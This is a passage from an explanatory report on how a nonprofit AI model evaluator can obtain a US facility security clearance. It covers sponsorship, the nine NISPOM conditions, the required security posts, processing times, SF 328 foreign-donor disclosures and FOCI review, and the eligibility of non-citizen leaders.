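- The evaluator keeps control of its test questions and sends information about its donors straight to DCSA.

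The agency would not be a party to the subcontract, so it would need matching terms in its own contract with the developer. Even then, the developer could decline to hire the evaluator again. A second classified contract, from an agency or another company, would protect the evaluator more because its clearance would no longer depend on one customer. Better still, the agency could hire the evaluator directly and arrange access to the model separately.

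### The nine conditions

Once it has a sponsor, an organization must still meet the nine conditions in Section 117.9(c) to get and keep a clearance.

| Condition | How a typical US nonprofit evaluator would fare |
|---|---|
| Needs classified access for a legitimate government requirement, consistent with national security | Depends on the sponsor's project; a general interest in AI safety is not enough |
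| Organized under federal, state, territorial or recognized tribal law | Meets it if incorporated in a US state |
| Located in the United States or its territories | Meets it with a US office |
| Has a record of integrity and lawful conduct in its business dealings | Usually meets it, though a new organization has little record to show |
| Has cleared officials in three required posts, none of them barred from government contracts | Often fails at first because its leaders have never held clearances |
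| Is not under FOCI to a degree inconsistent with the national interest | Depends on its donors, board and agreements |
| Has enough cleared employees to carry out the rule | Difficult for a small staff |
| Poses no unacceptable risk to national security | A judgment for the agency |
| Meets any other requirements for the information involved | Harder for nuclear or intelligence information |

Section 117.9 sets no minimum age, income or staff size, so a two-year-old nonprofit can qualify, but it could have trouble if it has never incorporated. Some new nonprofits operate as projects of a larger charity, which receives donations and employs staff for them. Section 117.9 makes a joint venture ineligible if it exists only by contract, and a project without its own legal identity would probably be ineligible for the same reason. Presumably, either the project would have to incorporate first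 or DCSA would have to clear the larger charity, which has its own board and donors.

If an evaluator has a parent organization, DCSA processes the two separately and may decide that the parent needs a clearance too. If so, the parent's clearance must be at least as high as the evaluator's.

The staffing condition is vaguer because the rule gives no number. An evaluator with twelve employees might get by with a cleared director, a cleared security officer and two cleared engineers, but it would have trouble if the security officer was also the only engineer who could run the classified test.

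### The three required posts

The three posts are senior management official, facility security officer and insider threat program senior official. The security officer and insider threat official must be US citizens and employees of the organization. The senior management official normally has to be a citizen too, because the post requires a clearance.

The senior management official has ultimate responsibility for the organization's work and, in a nonprofit, is usually the executive director. Under section 117.7 of the NISPOM rule, this official appoints the other two officials in writing, stays informed about the classified work and remains accountable for it, so an executive director cannot delegate the whole matter to a head of security.

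The facility security officer runs the security program day to day, which includes supervising protective measures, arranging training and dealing with DCSA. The insider threat official runs a program to detect employees who might misuse their access, deliberately or by accident. In a small nonprofit, this could mean combining warning signs that personnel, computer security and management staff would otherwise see separately.

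One person may hold more than one post, which helps a small evaluator, but if that person leaves, all of those posts become vacant at once. DCSA may let a new senior management official start work while waiting for a clearance if the board formally excludes the official from classified information and a cleared employee covers the security duties. The other two posts must always have a cleared employee in them, so a nonprofit should have a second cleared employee ready to take over as security officer.

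DCSA may also require clearances for other key management personnel, such as the chair of the board. MITRE has recommended adding a fourth required post for new applicants, the manager responsible for the security of classified computer systems.

### From sponsorship to a decision

Before it has a sponsor, the evaluator can get the CAGE code it needs, a government identifier for organizations that do business with federal agencies. It should also choose its facility security officer, because the sponsorship request must include that person's contact details, according to *Facility Security Clearance Basics*, a law firm guide from Cooley GO.

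The sponsor then submits a request through DCSA's online system. According to an older Department of Defense briefing, a request made after a contract award includes DD Form 254, the statement of work and written authorization from the contracting agency. A request made before the award has to identify the solicitation and show that bidders need classified access. DCSA can approve the request, deny it or ask for more information.

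If DCSA approves, it sends the evaluator a welcome email, and two deadlines run from that date. *Getting a Facility Clearance* (Jones, 2026), a guide published by the job board ClearedJobs.Net, lists Day 20 for governance documents and forms, and Day 45 for the key managers' investigation requests and fingerprints. Weekends and holidays count. The package includes the SF 328 on foreign ties, a list of key managers, written appointments to the security posts, and a security agreement with the government. A nonprofit would also supply its articles of incorporation and bylaws.

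Meeting the second deadline depends partly on DCSA, because the evaluator's security officer cannot submit the investigation requests until DCSA has reviewed the first set of papers. Jones advises calling DCSA if it has not done so by about Day 30.

DCSA then examines the organization's structure and foreign ties, and the government investigates any managers who need new clearances. At the same time, the organization can put forward engineers who need access to prepare a bid. Their cases do not delay the organization's clearance.

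DCSA may, entirely at its discretion, grant an interim clearance while the full investigations continue. The criteria in its 2021 handbook are no unresolved foreign ownership, key managers with at least interim clearances, and a completed orientation meeting. An interim clearance could let an evaluator start months earlier, but it does not give access to every category of classified information. DCSA will withdraw it if the evaluator cannot or will not finish the clearance process.

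A final clearance lasts until DCSA terminates or revokes it, or the holder asks to give it up. Storing and processing classified material require separate approvals, which can take longer than the evaluator expects. The minutes of a March 2026 meeting of NISPPAC, the program's advisory committee of government and industry members, record an industry complaint that facility accreditation takes 12 to 18 months (NISPPAC, 2026). DCSA said at the same meeting that it authorized classified computer systems in 64 days on average.

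Working on another organization's site avoids those approvals but may mean less help from DCSA. *Industrial Security* (2026), an April report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes a national center that oversees about 5,000 cleared facilities with no classified material on site and no FOCI. In June 2025 the center had 11 civilian employees and 47 contractors. DCSA's regional staff criticized the center in all 12 of GAO's focus groups, often for having too few people.

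### Processing time, returned packages and cost

There is no official average time for a facility clearance. DCSA says it cannot provide a timeline because there are too many variables, and Jones found no average in documents from DCSA, GAO or the budget. Budget figures show 247 cases pending in fiscal 2025, down from 307 and 482 in earlier figures. DCSA issued 1,132 facility clearances that year. An applicant cannot tell from the number of pending cases how long its own case will take.

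The government publishes times for personnel clearances, which matter a great deal if an evaluator's leaders have never held one. ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site, reports that an initial Secret clearance for a contractor employee takes 197 days from start to finish, and an initial Top Secret clearance takes 243. Adjudication, the decision that follows the investigation, takes more than half of that time. A foreign-influence problem can add to the delay. Companies told MITRE that FOCI review and mitigation commonly take 40 weeks or more.

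In its June 2026 strategic plan, DCSA (2026) aims to be much faster, completing facility clearance and FOCI vetting within 14 days of receiving a package in 90% of cases and within 30 days in the rest. The plan does not explain how DCSA would meet this target when an organization's director still needs a six-month investigation and decision. The target may cover only DCSA's review of the organization. The plan also relies on a new computer system that DCSA expects to have fully working by the end of fiscal 2027, although officials told GAO that its last part, which includes facility clearances, would arrive in fiscal 2028. It is therefore too early for an evaluator to plan a project around the 14-day figure.

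Most applicants have to correct their paperwork at least once. DCSA's *Updated Sponsorship and Facility Clearance Package Submission Procedures* (2023) put the rejection rate at 53% for sponsorship packages and 70% for packages seeking a new or upgraded clearance. DCSA wanted to bring both down to about 15%. In December 2025, according to Jones, DCSA said it was returning 67% of the roughly 1,500 to 1,700 packages it received each year. That is still far above the goal, but the figure combines package types that DCSA counted separately in 2023, so it does not show whether either rate has improved.

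DCSA charges no application fee and pays for the investigations. Its whole industrial security mission cost the government $163.2 million in fiscal 2025, according to GAO. No official estimate appears to exist of what a small nonprofit would spend on a security officer's time, legal advice, training and record keeping. If the evaluator works at someone else's site, salaries will probably be the largest expense. Its own secure rooms and computers could cost far more.

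### Why applications fail

DCSA's facility clearance staff listed the lack of an obvious need for classified information among their five most common reasons for rejecting a sponsorship, as Jones reports from a 2022 briefing. A request to "support national security testing of frontier models" would invite this objection. The sponsor could make a stronger case by naming the classified threat reports that the evaluator's engineers must read and explaining why the engineers could not write the test without them. The request must also agree with DD Form 254, since contradictions between the two were another common reason for rejection.

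Other applications fail because the organization's documents are incomplete or inconsistent. DCSA attributes many returned packages to problems with ownership charts, vague answers on the SF 328, and lists of key managers that do not match the governance documents. A nonprofit can easily make the last mistake if, for example, its bylaws give a treasurer power over all contracts but its list names only the executive director and the board chair. The evaluator should compare its bylaws, board minutes and forms before submitting anything.

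Under the 2023 procedures, DCSA returns an incomplete package once, with an explanation and a new deadline. If the sponsor resubmits the sponsorship package with the same defect, DCSA rejects it and the sponsor must start again. If the evaluator resubmits its own package with the same defect, DCSA stops the process, but the evaluator can submit a new package under the existing sponsorship. New questions that arise from a corrected answer do not count as a repeated defect.

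A project can also end before the clearance decision. If an agency awards a six-month testing contract to a nonprofit whose director has never held a clearance, the contract would probably end first, because a Secret clearance currently takes 197 days on average. The nonprofit might then no longer have a need that justified further processing. For prospective subcontractors, the rule allows processing to continue even if the clearance will not be ready for the current bid. For a direct contract, the evaluator should ask for a longer term or a start date tied to the clearance.

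### Recent changes for newcomers

Several changes in 2025 and 2026 could make the process easier, but none lets an organization apply for itself. The most useful may be a pilot program under section 874 of the 2025 National Defense Authorization Act. According to NISPPAC minutes, it lets small defense contractors and universities do Secret and Top Secret work on a commercial provider's classified systems instead of building their own. The minutes do not mention other nonprofits, so an evaluator should ask DCSA whether it could take part. It should also ask whether the provider has enough computing power to run the model.

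Since January 2026, contractors that follow DCSA's procedures have also been able to approve their own open storage areas, which are rooms where classified material can stay outside a safe. This would help an evaluator that already had a clearance and wanted to expand.

Most changes to sponsorship are still proposals. MITRE recommended that agencies finish DD Form 254 before they ask for bids and sponsor more newcomers directly. In March 2026 a Defense Department official said the department would consider MITRE's recommendations together with GAO's report. If the department adopts the first recommendation, an evaluator could seek sponsorship while competing for a contract instead of after winning it.

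Better instructions and software may arrive sooner. In March, DCSA had a new facility clearance handbook in final internal review and hoped it would lead to fewer rejected sponsorship packages from newcomers. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, is paying two companies to develop TurboFCL, software that asks applicants questions in plain English and checks their answers for errors. Prototypes were due in December 2025, with pilot tests to follow in 2026.

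## Foreign donors and the certificate of foreign interests

A sponsored evaluator discloses its foreign ties on the SF 328, and DCSA cannot decide on a facility clearance without the form. The evaluator answers nine yes-or-no questions and attaches supporting documents. An official with authority to bind the organization then signs the form in front of a witness.

DCSA introduced a longer version of Standard Form 328 in May 2025. Friedman, McAllister and colleagues (2025), in *DCSA Releases Updated Standard Form 328, Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests*, describe several changes that matter to nonprofits. Applicants must now disclose grants and side letters (supplementary agreements outside the main contract) and count gifts, tuition and endowments as income. DCSA also lowered the threshold for combined foreign income from 30 percent to 15 percent. According to Squire Patton Boggs'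 *New, More Comprehensive Standard Form (SF) 328 (Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests)*, many recent applicants had already had to supply much of the newly required detail after filing.

The current revision of the certificate dates from February 2026, according to GSA's download page, *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2026). Jones's *FOCI and the SF-328* describes its questions and percentage thresholds, which match those in the May 2025 version, the Department of Defense's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2025). Jones does not cover the special instructions for nonprofits, so an evaluator that drafted its answers from the 2025 version should check those instructions on the current form before filing.

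The government estimates that the form takes 100 minutes on average. A nonprofit with many foreign grants will need much longer, since it has to collect the agreements and find out who controls each donor. An incomplete or misleading answer can lead DCSA to deny or revoke a clearance, and knowingly giving a false one is a federal crime. An evaluator that is unsure whether it must report a gift is better off disclosing it with an explanation than interpreting the form narrowly to leave it out.

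### The nine questions

| Question | Subject | Likely answer from a donor-funded nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A foreign person's ownership of 5 percent or more of the organization | No, if it has no shares or other ownership interests |
| 2 | The organization's ownership of 10 percent or more of a foreign entity | No, unless it has an affiliate abroad |
| 3 | Foreign persons on the board or in management | Depends on its leaders |
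| 4 | A foreign person's power over appointments, decisions or activities | Depends on its bylaws and grant agreements |
| 5 | Any contract, grant or other arrangement with a foreign person | Yes, if it has even one foreign grant or supplier |
| 6 | Debts, liabilities or obligations to a foreign person | Depends on its loans and on the refund terms of its grants |
| 7 | Income of 5 percent or more from one foreign person, or 15 percent or more from all of them | Depends on the last fiscal year |
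| 8 | Managers who also work for, advise or represent a foreign person | Depends on its leaders' outside roles |
| 9 | Any other means of foreign control or influence | Usually no, if the earlier answers are complete |

Question 1 is easy for most nonprofits, but the form treats an organization and its subsidiaries as one, so an evaluator that owns a for-profit testing company would have to count that company's foreign investors. The question also covers a foreign person's share of the organization's "total capital commitment," which the form defines as the money and property an enterprise uses in its business. A nonprofit would ordinarily answer "no" even if a foreign donor supplied 6 percent of its budget, because the question is about ownership and a donor acquires none, although the definition might include that donor if read literally. The nonprofit would disclose the gift elsewhere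 on the form.

The 10 percent ownership test in question 2 could be hard to apply for an evaluator with a sister organization in London, because a British charity usually has no shares. If the American nonprofit appoints the charity's board, it should describe the relationship whether it answers "yes" or "no". If it relies on the charity for research, software or administration, it must answer "yes" to question 5.

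Question 6 covers bank loans and any other "obligations" to a foreign person, which could include a promise to return unspent grant money. It also covers debts to an American company that a foreign person owns or controls, such as the US subsidiary of a foreign bank. An applicant that answers "yes" must report its total assets and liabilities for the last three fiscal years.

### Which donors are foreign persons

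The form uses the definition of "foreign person" from the rules of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. Under those rules, reprinted by CustomsMobile, a foreign person is a foreign national, government or entity, or any organization that one of these controls or could control.

For individuals, the test is nationality. The Treasury Department's *Final FIRRMA Regulations Part 800 Unofficial* defines a US national as a citizen or someone who owes permanent allegiance to the United States. The second group is very small, and the NISPOM rule's definitions, in the eCFR, give people born in American Samoa as an example.

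A donor who was born in Canada and became a US citizen is not a foreign person for the certificate, even if the donor is still a Canadian citizen. A Canadian with a green card is a foreign person for the certificate but not under the export rules, so an evaluator cannot use one list of foreign persons for both.

A donation from a US citizen can still involve a foreign interest if the money came from someone else. For example, a parent in Singapore might give a US citizen $2 million to donate to an evaluator. The form covers indirect power and unwritten understandings, and the parent may have both. An evaluator that knows where the money came from should disclose it.

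Foreign foundations are usually easy to classify. A foundation organized under British law and run from London is a foreign entity. An exception covers organizations whose equity belongs mostly to US nationals, but a charity has no equity, so it probably could not use the exception even if Americans had given all its money.

A foundation organized in Bermuda but managed from New York would probably not be a foreign entity under the investment rules, because its main place of business is in the United States. It would still be a foreign interest under the NISPOM rule, so DCSA would have to consider the foundation's power over the evaluator when deciding whether the evaluator is under FOCI. The evaluator should disclose the foundation and explain why it might not meet the form's definition.

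### American foundations under foreign control

An American foundation can be a foreign person if a foreign citizen controls it. The eCFR's *Control* defines control as the power, whether or not it is used, to decide important matters such as major spending, the operating budget or the appointment of senior managers. This power can come from board seats, contracts or informal arrangements.

The regulation's examples concern companies, but they help with foundations too. They show that control depends on the powers attached to a stake, so a small stake can be enough. An investor with 13 percent of a company's shares and the right to appoint one of its seven directors does not control it, assuming the investor has no other significant rights. An investor with 9 percent does control the company if it can veto the dismissal of senior executives.

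A Delaware foundation with five trustees, one of whom is its founder, a German citizen, is probably not a foreign person if the founder has one vote and no special rights. It is a foreign person if the founder can replace the other trustees, even if the founder has never done so. If three of the trustees are German siblings, the evaluator would need to know whether they act together, because family ties and informal cooperation both count under the regulation.

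A foundation is not foreign merely because its endowment came from abroad. If the German founder had given the money, left the board and kept no powers over the foundation, American trustees would control it.

Evaluators can seldom settle these questions from public records. A foundation's tax return lists its trustees but not their citizenship. An evaluator could ask each large funder to state in writing where it was organized, who can appoint or remove its trustees, and whether any of those people are not US nationals. This request is reasonable for a $1 million grant but excessive for a $100 donation.

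### Question 4: power over appointments and decisions

An evaluator must answer "yes" to question 4 if a foreign person can control appointments to its board or management, or can control or direct "any decisions or activities" of the organization. The power counts even if it is indirect, unused or absent from the governing documents.

For a nonprofit, this power is most likely to appear in a grant agreement. An evaluator should answer "yes" if a foreign foundation has the right to choose a trustee, approve a new executive director, change the test plan, or stop the evaluator from publishing results. The last two rights let the funder direct the evaluator's main activity, even though the funder may see them as routine project supervision.

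Most grants have milder conditions. The donor might require the evaluator to spend the money on testing for biological risks, report once a year and return whatever it does not spend. The form leaves unclear whether restricting how a grant is spent amounts to directing an activity. There is a good argument that it does not, because the evaluator chose to accept the grant and can still run its other projects as it likes. That argument is weaker if the grant pays for most of the evaluator's work.

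A donor's right to stop payments raises a similar problem. In one example in the investment rules, a fund controls a company because it can terminate the company's significant contracts with others. A donor that can only end its own grant has much less power, unless the evaluator could not survive without the money.

A foreign donor can also gain influence without any written term. Suppose a Swiss donor has no formal rights, but the board has asked for the donor's approval before hiring each of its last two directors. The instructions require an applicant to describe a foreign person's authority "whether or not supported by governance documentation," so the board should disclose the practice even if it asked only to be polite.

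Question 4 is broader than the legal test for FOCI, which also requires a risk to classified information or classified work. For example, a foreign donor's right to choose the topic of an annual public lecture might require a "yes" on the form but would be very unlikely to amount to FOCI. The applicant must attach its bylaws or similar documents even if it answers "no", so DCSA can check the answer.

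### Question 5: grants and arrangements of any size

Question 5 has no minimum amount. A $5,000 grant from a Dutch foundation requires a "yes," as does an unpaid agreement to test a French company's model. The form's definition of "understanding" includes unwritten and implied agreements, so a foreign donor's spoken promise to fund next year's work counts too.

The form takes its definition of "grant" from the NISPOM rule, which defines a grant as a type of US government assistance. Read literally, this definition excludes grants from foreign foundations. The exclusion makes little practical difference, because a foundation's grant nearly always comes with an agreement, and the question covers agreements separately.

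It is less clear whether an unsolicited donation with no conditions counts as an "arrangement." A supporter in Toronto who gives $50 through a website, for example, has arguably not agreed to anything with the evaluator. It would still be sensible to include such donations, because the instructions make this fairly easy. An applicant with many foreign ties may give totals by country if the ties have nothing to do with defense or nuclear matters and represent less than 5 percent of its gross income.

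The applicant must list larger or more sensitive ties individually. For each, it must give the foreign person's name, citizenship and address, the nature and length of the relationship, and the share of the applicant's income that comes from it. It must also describe any technology or services involved and state whether they relate to defense, nuclear, classified or export-controlled work. An evaluator that tests models for a foreign government would therefore have to describe the tests as well as the payment.

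The applicant cannot use the summary by country for some suppliers, however small the contract. It must identify every foreign supplier whose products or services it uses in US government work, as well as foreign persons who provide services such as computing support, recruiting, accounting or legal advice. A nonprofit that pays a freelance programmer in Poland to maintain its testing software would have to name the programmer.

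The form's instructions require an applicant to make "all reasonable efforts" to identify its foreign ties, including due diligence and training for staff who negotiate agreements. DCSA does not expect the applicant to ask every vendor and customer about its nationality. In practice, the person who signs grant agreements should know what the form covers and tell the security officer about each foreign tie.

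### Extra disclosures for nonprofits

Crowell's *New SF-328 Released and Embedded Guidance Seeks More Information Up Front* (2025) points out that the instructions differ for companies, nonprofits and academic institutions. A nonprofit that answers "yes" to question 5 must provide three more things:

- a breakdown of foreign participants or members by country, with their number and their percentage of the total
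- details of any foreign person with special rights or representation
- a description of its levels of membership or participation and the rights that come with each

These requirements suit a professional society with thousands of members better than an evaluator with forty employees. Most evaluators have no members, but "participation" could include visiting fellows, volunteers or an advisory council. An evaluator might report that it has no members and then describe any such groups. If it has a donors' circle whose members meet the executive director every quarter, it should explain what the members receive and whether any are foreign persons.

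A university reports different details, including the numbers of foreign graduate students and faculty in the school or program that does the government work.

### Question 7: the 5 and 15 percent thresholds

An applicant must answer "yes" to the first part of Question 7 if any one foreign person supplied 5 percent or more of its income in the last fiscal year, and to the second part if all foreign persons together supplied 15 percent or more.

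Suppose an evaluator had revenue of $20 million, all from gifts and grants, and three of its funders were foreign persons. The last column of the table shows what would have happened if an American foundation had given another $10 million that year.

| Foreign funder | Amount | Share of $20 million | Share of $30 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | $1.2 million | 6% | 4% |
| British foundation | $0.8 million | 4% | 2.7% |
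| Government body | $1.1 million | 5.5% | 3.7% |
| All three | $3.1 million | 15.5% | 10.3% |

With revenue of $20 million, the evaluator must answer "yes" to both parts. The individual and the government body each provide more than 5 percent of that revenue, and the three funders together provide more than 15 percent. Before May 2025 the threshold for the combined share was 30 percent, and these funders would have been well below it.

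With the extra American grant, both answers become "no," although the foreign funders gave as much as before. The answer to question 5 is still "yes." Under question 7, the instructions require the evaluator to list its foreign income by source whether it answers "yes" or "no," so DCSA will still see the same three funders.

The change may also last only a year. Under US accounting rules, a nonprofit generally records an unconditional grant as revenue when the donor promises it, even if the donor pays it over several years. If the $10 million was a three-year grant of this kind, the next year's revenue could fall back to $20 million. The same foreign gifts would then exceed both thresholds again.

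Question 7 leaves some doubt about what the percentages are based on. It refers to "total revenue, net income, tuition, gifts, or endowments," while the instructions mention only revenue and net income. If $10 million of the $30 million came from testing fees and the rest from gifts, the individual's $1.2 million would be 4 percent of revenue but 6 percent of gifts. An evaluator in this position should show both calculations and ask DCSA which one applies.

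Net income is even harder to apply. If the evaluator spent $19.5 million of its $20 million in revenue, its net income was $500,000, and there is no obvious way to decide which donors supplied it. Total revenue is a much more sensible basis for a nonprofit.

Question 7 of the form covers donations to an independent nonprofit evaluator because they are part of its total revenue. This applies even if the nonprofit argues that it receives no "gifts" in the form's sense, since the form's definition includes only transfers of assets "to an academic institution."

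Question 7 covers one past fiscal year, so the answer can also leave out a recent change. A $5 million foreign gift that arrived the week after the year ended would not affect the percentages. The evaluator would still have to disclose any agreement behind the gift under question 5, and should mention the amount.

### Donor-advised funds, anonymous gifts and cryptocurrency

A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The charity legally owns the money once the donor gives it, but the donor can recommend which organizations receive grants. If a French citizen recommends a $1 million grant to an evaluator through an American charity, the evaluator receives the money from the charity, which is not a foreign person.

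The form's instructions do not mention donor-advised funds. Legally, the evaluator's grant came from an American source. But the charities that run these funds usually follow their donors' recommendations, so the French donor may have real influence over whether the grants continue. The donor may also have discussed the work directly with the evaluator, which could count as an understanding under question 5. An evaluator that knows who the donor is should disclose the arrangement and calculate its answer to question 7 with and without the grant, so that DCSA can decide how to treat it.

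Small anonymous gifts are manageable because the official who signs the form certifies that the answers are correct to the best of their knowledge, and nobody could trace every $20 donation. But a single anonymous gift of $2 million to the evaluator in the example would be 10 percent of its revenue, enough to change the answer to question 7. The evaluator could ask the lawyer or charity that delivered the money to confirm in writing that the donor is a US national and is not acting for anyone else. If it cannot get that confirmation, it should report the source as unknown instead of counting the gift as American.

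An evaluator that knows a donor's identity may have to disclose it to DCSA even if the donor wants to avoid publicity, so it should not promise complete secrecy in a gift agreement. It could promise not to publish the donor's name, with an exception for disclosures to the government.

Cryptocurrency donations can be anonymous in the same way, since a wallet address does not identify its owner. The form's list of assets a donor might give does not include cryptocurrency, but the list is not exhaustive, and the donation would be part of the evaluator's revenue anyway.

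The price of donated cryptocurrency can change before the evaluator sells it, and the form does not specify a valuation date. Suppose a foreign donor gives cryptocurrency worth $900,000 on the day it arrives, and the evaluator sells it a month later for $1.1 million. If total revenue is $20 million, the gift is 4.5 percent of revenue at the first price and 5.5 percent at the second. The value on receipt is the natural choice, since a nonprofit would normally record the gift at that value and treat the later gain as investment income. The evaluator should keep a record of the price it used.

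### What happens after a "yes"

A "yes" leads DCSA to examine the foreign tie, but does not disqualify the organization. DCSA must first decide whether the tie amounts to FOCI at all. Under section 2004.34(c), in the eCFR, it considers these factors together:

- any record of economic or government espionage against US targets
- any enforcement action for transferring technology without authorization
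- the organization's compliance with US laws, regulations and contracts
- the type and sensitivity of the information it would receive
- the source, nature and extent of the foreign influence
- relevant security agreements between the United States and other countries
- ownership or control by a foreign government
- anything else that shows a foreign interest could control or influence the organization

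The evaluator in the example would have a good case that it is not under FOCI. It could lose any one of its foreign funders and keep at least 94 percent of its revenue. If the gifts came without board seats or control over its work, a funder probably could not "direct or decide" anything that endangered classified information. The case would be much weaker if one foreign foundation supplied 60 percent of the budget and could decline to renew its funding each year.

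The donor's identity matters as well as the percentages. DCSA would probably worry more about $1.1 million from a Chinese government body than about $1.2 million from a retired Australian engineer. A British funder would benefit from the long-standing agreements under which Britain and the United States share classified information. The planned work also matters. A foreign tie that DCSA could accept for a Secret project on common software flaws might be unacceptable for a project using nuclear weapons data.

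If DCSA finds FOCI, the evaluator is ineligible until it offsets or removes the influence. The evaluator can appeal the finding, and DCSA must tell it how to do so.

Little public evidence shows how often foreign donations cause trouble. According to Jones, no federal source publishes the number of cleared facilities that operate under measures to offset foreign influence. An evaluator therefore cannot look up how DCSA treated other nonprofits with a 6 percent foreign donor. It should discuss its largest foreign gifts with its sponsor before anyone commits to a project schedule.

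### Dependence on one American funder

The FOCI rules address foreign power over an organization, not the power of domestic donors. An evaluator could therefore receive 90 percent of its money from one American foundation and have no FOCI problem, provided that no foreign person controls the foundation.

Such a donor could still threaten the evaluator's independence. It might discourage tests of a company in which it owns shares, or lose interest in an evaluator whose findings undermine its preferred policies. Even without a demand from the donor, staff who know that one foundation pays their salaries may avoid upsetting it. None of this would require a "yes" on the SF 328, although a conflict of interest might matter under the separate procurement rules.

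An evaluator may have to trade off its foreign share of revenue against its dependence on a single funder. The $10 million American grant in the example brought the foreign shares below both thresholds, but it also made one funder responsible for a third of the evaluator's revenue. An evaluator that receives $15 million of its $20 million in revenue from a single American foundation could replace $3 million of that with $1 million from each of three foreign foundations. Its dependence on the American funder would fall from 75 percent to 60 percent, but it would have to answer "yes" to both parts of question 7.

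Having several medium-sized American funders would be best for both the clearance application and readers' trust, but a young nonprofit may not be able to find them. An evaluator that must rely on one American donor could ask for a multi-year grant that the donor cannot cancel because of a test result. It could also publish the donor's share of its budget and keep the donor out of decisions about individual tests. These steps would do little for its clearance application, but they would give readers more reason to trust its results.

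### Congressional scrutiny of foreign money in nonprofits

Foreign donations can also attract political attention. *Congressional Spotlight on FARA* (Capeloto, 2026) describes a House Ways and Means Committee hearing in early 2026 on foreign influence in American nonprofits, with a focus on China. Witnesses called for stronger enforcement against nonprofits under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which requires people who do political and certain other work for foreign principals to register with the Justice Department.

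A bill introduced in 2025, the FRONT Act, would require certain tax-exempt organizations to register under FARA if they received money from a "foreign country of concern." The bill would presumably not cover an evaluator with a British donor, but one with a Chinese donor might have to register even if the donation came without conditions. As of February 2026, most pending bills to change FARA had made little progress. Capeloto also reports that the threat of criminal prosecution under FARA had decreased.

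Individual members of Congress have asked the Justice Department to investigate particular groups. In November 2025, Representative Lance Gooden urged the department to look into claims that the Chinese Communist Party was sending money through climate charities. In February 2026, Senator Josh Hawley asked it to examine who was funding protests in Minnesota and other states. None of the developments Capeloto describes involves an AI evaluator.

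Nonprofit groups have objected to FARA's breadth for years. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which has campaigned to narrow the act, argues that its vague terms could force charities to register as foreign agents because of ordinary cooperation with partners abroad. Supporters of stricter rules reply that foreign governments exploit gaps in the current ones. An evaluator's risk of having to register would depend partly on what it does with its findings. One that publishes technical results is at less risk than one that lobbies Congress on AI policy with a foreign government's money.

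Foreign donors named on an SF 328 have some protection from publicity. A completed form is controlled unclassified information, and if the applicant marks it as confidential, the government will use any applicable exemptions to withhold it when responding to public records requests. Those exemptions do not entitle an agency to withhold the form from Congress, which a foreign donor that wants to stay out of a political dispute should know before giving.

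## Leaders and staff who are not US citizens or have foreign ties

An evaluator's foreign-born founder could run a cleared organization as a naturalized US citizen, even while holding a second citizenship. A founder with only permanent residency or a work visa ordinarily could not, but might be able to sit on the organization's board.

### Who can hold which post

The table shows how sections 117.7, 117.9 and 117.10 of the NISPOM rule, in the eCFR, apply to an evaluator's main posts.

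| Post | US citizen, including naturalized and dual citizens | Permanent resident or visa holder |
|---|---|---|
| Senior management official | Yes, with a clearance | No, apart from a rare exception |
| Facility security officer | Yes, with a clearance | No |
| Insider threat official | Yes, with a clearance | No, apart from the same exception |
| Board chair | Yes, with a clearance or an exclusion, as DCSA decides | Only if DCSA accepts an exclusion |
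| Ordinary director | Yes, with a clearance or an exclusion, as DCSA decides | Only if DCSA accepts an exclusion, which is easier to justify than for a chair |
| Researcher on classified work | Yes, with a clearance | Only with a limited access authorization |
| Researcher on unclassified work | Yes | Yes, subject to export controls and the developer's terms |

A naturalized citizen is as eligible for a clearance as someone born in the United States (ClearanceJobs, *Can a Non Citizen Work in a National Security Job*, 2020). The applicant must show the employer proof of citizenship, such as a naturalization certificate or a current or expired US passport.

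Dual citizens can hold the same posts. *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026), a guide that the research organization RAND prepared for the government, says they are not "foreign nationals" in the clearance process but adds that individual agencies may have additional standards for them. An evaluator should therefore ask its sponsor about those standards before it appoints a dual citizen to a required post.

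The clearance rules treat permanent residents the same as people on work visas, however long they have lived in the US. The distinction matters more for export controls, which usually exempt green card holders. It also affects how soon someone could become eligible for a clearance, because a permanent resident can usually apply for citizenship after five years, while a visa holder would normally have to get a green card first.

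Federal law generally forbids employers to reject permanent residents because of their citizenship, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires citizenship, so an evaluator should not hire only citizens. It can safely require citizenship of its security officer, but probably not of an engineer who will do only unclassified work.

The rare exception in the table is a limited determination under section 117.11(e), for an organization that cannot or will not offset its foreign influence. A government agency must tell DCSA that the organization's access to classified information is essential to a particular contract. The United States must also have an industrial security agreement with the country the influence comes from. Key managers other than the security officer may be citizens of that country if its government provides security assurances. The clearance covers only that contract,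 even for the organization's American staff.

### How exclusion works

An exclusion allows an official to stay in post without a clearance. It is available for US citizens as well as non-citizens, and it has five steps:

1. The organization lists its key management personnel, including anyone with direct or indirect authority to influence its management or its classified work.
2. DCSA decides which officials outside the three required posts need clearances and which ones the organization may exclude.
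3. The board passes a resolution that names the person and position and uses the wording in the regulation.
4. The organization keeps a record of the resolution and sends DCSA a copy.
5. If the official leaves or changes posts, the organization reports the change and says whether the replacement has a clearance or an exclusion.

Two other sections of the rule refer to the wrong paragraph for this procedure, which is in section 117.7(c)(2).

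The resolution must state that the person does not need classified information, will not have it, and can be effectively kept from it. It must also state that the person "does not occupy a position that would enable them to adversely affect" the organization's classified work. A board could easily say this of a director with one vote in nine and no special powers, but less easily of a chair who supervises the executive director and breaks tied votes. The board could give those powers over classified work to a cleared vice chair before asking DCSA to accept the chair's exclusion.

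Another version of the resolution applies only to information classified above a director's own clearance. A director with a Secret clearance could use it at an organization cleared to Top Secret and still discuss the Secret work.

### Why exclusion does not work for a founder who runs the organization

A founder who is also the executive director is normally the senior management official, who must hold a clearance. The official has to make decisions based on classified threat reports, which a person excluded from classified access could not read. The board also could not truthfully say that the founder has no power over classified work.

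Changing job titles would not solve the problem. The rule defines the senior management official as an employee with ultimate authority over the organization's operations. If a founder gave a deputy the title but could still overrule the deputy's decisions, the deputy would not meet the definition.

The temporary exclusion for a new senior management official does not help non-citizens either. The board does not have to say that the official lacks power over classified work, but the official must already be going through the clearance process, which a non-citizen cannot do. A permanent resident waiting for a naturalization ceremony would therefore have to become a citizen first.

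### Limited access authorizations for non-citizens

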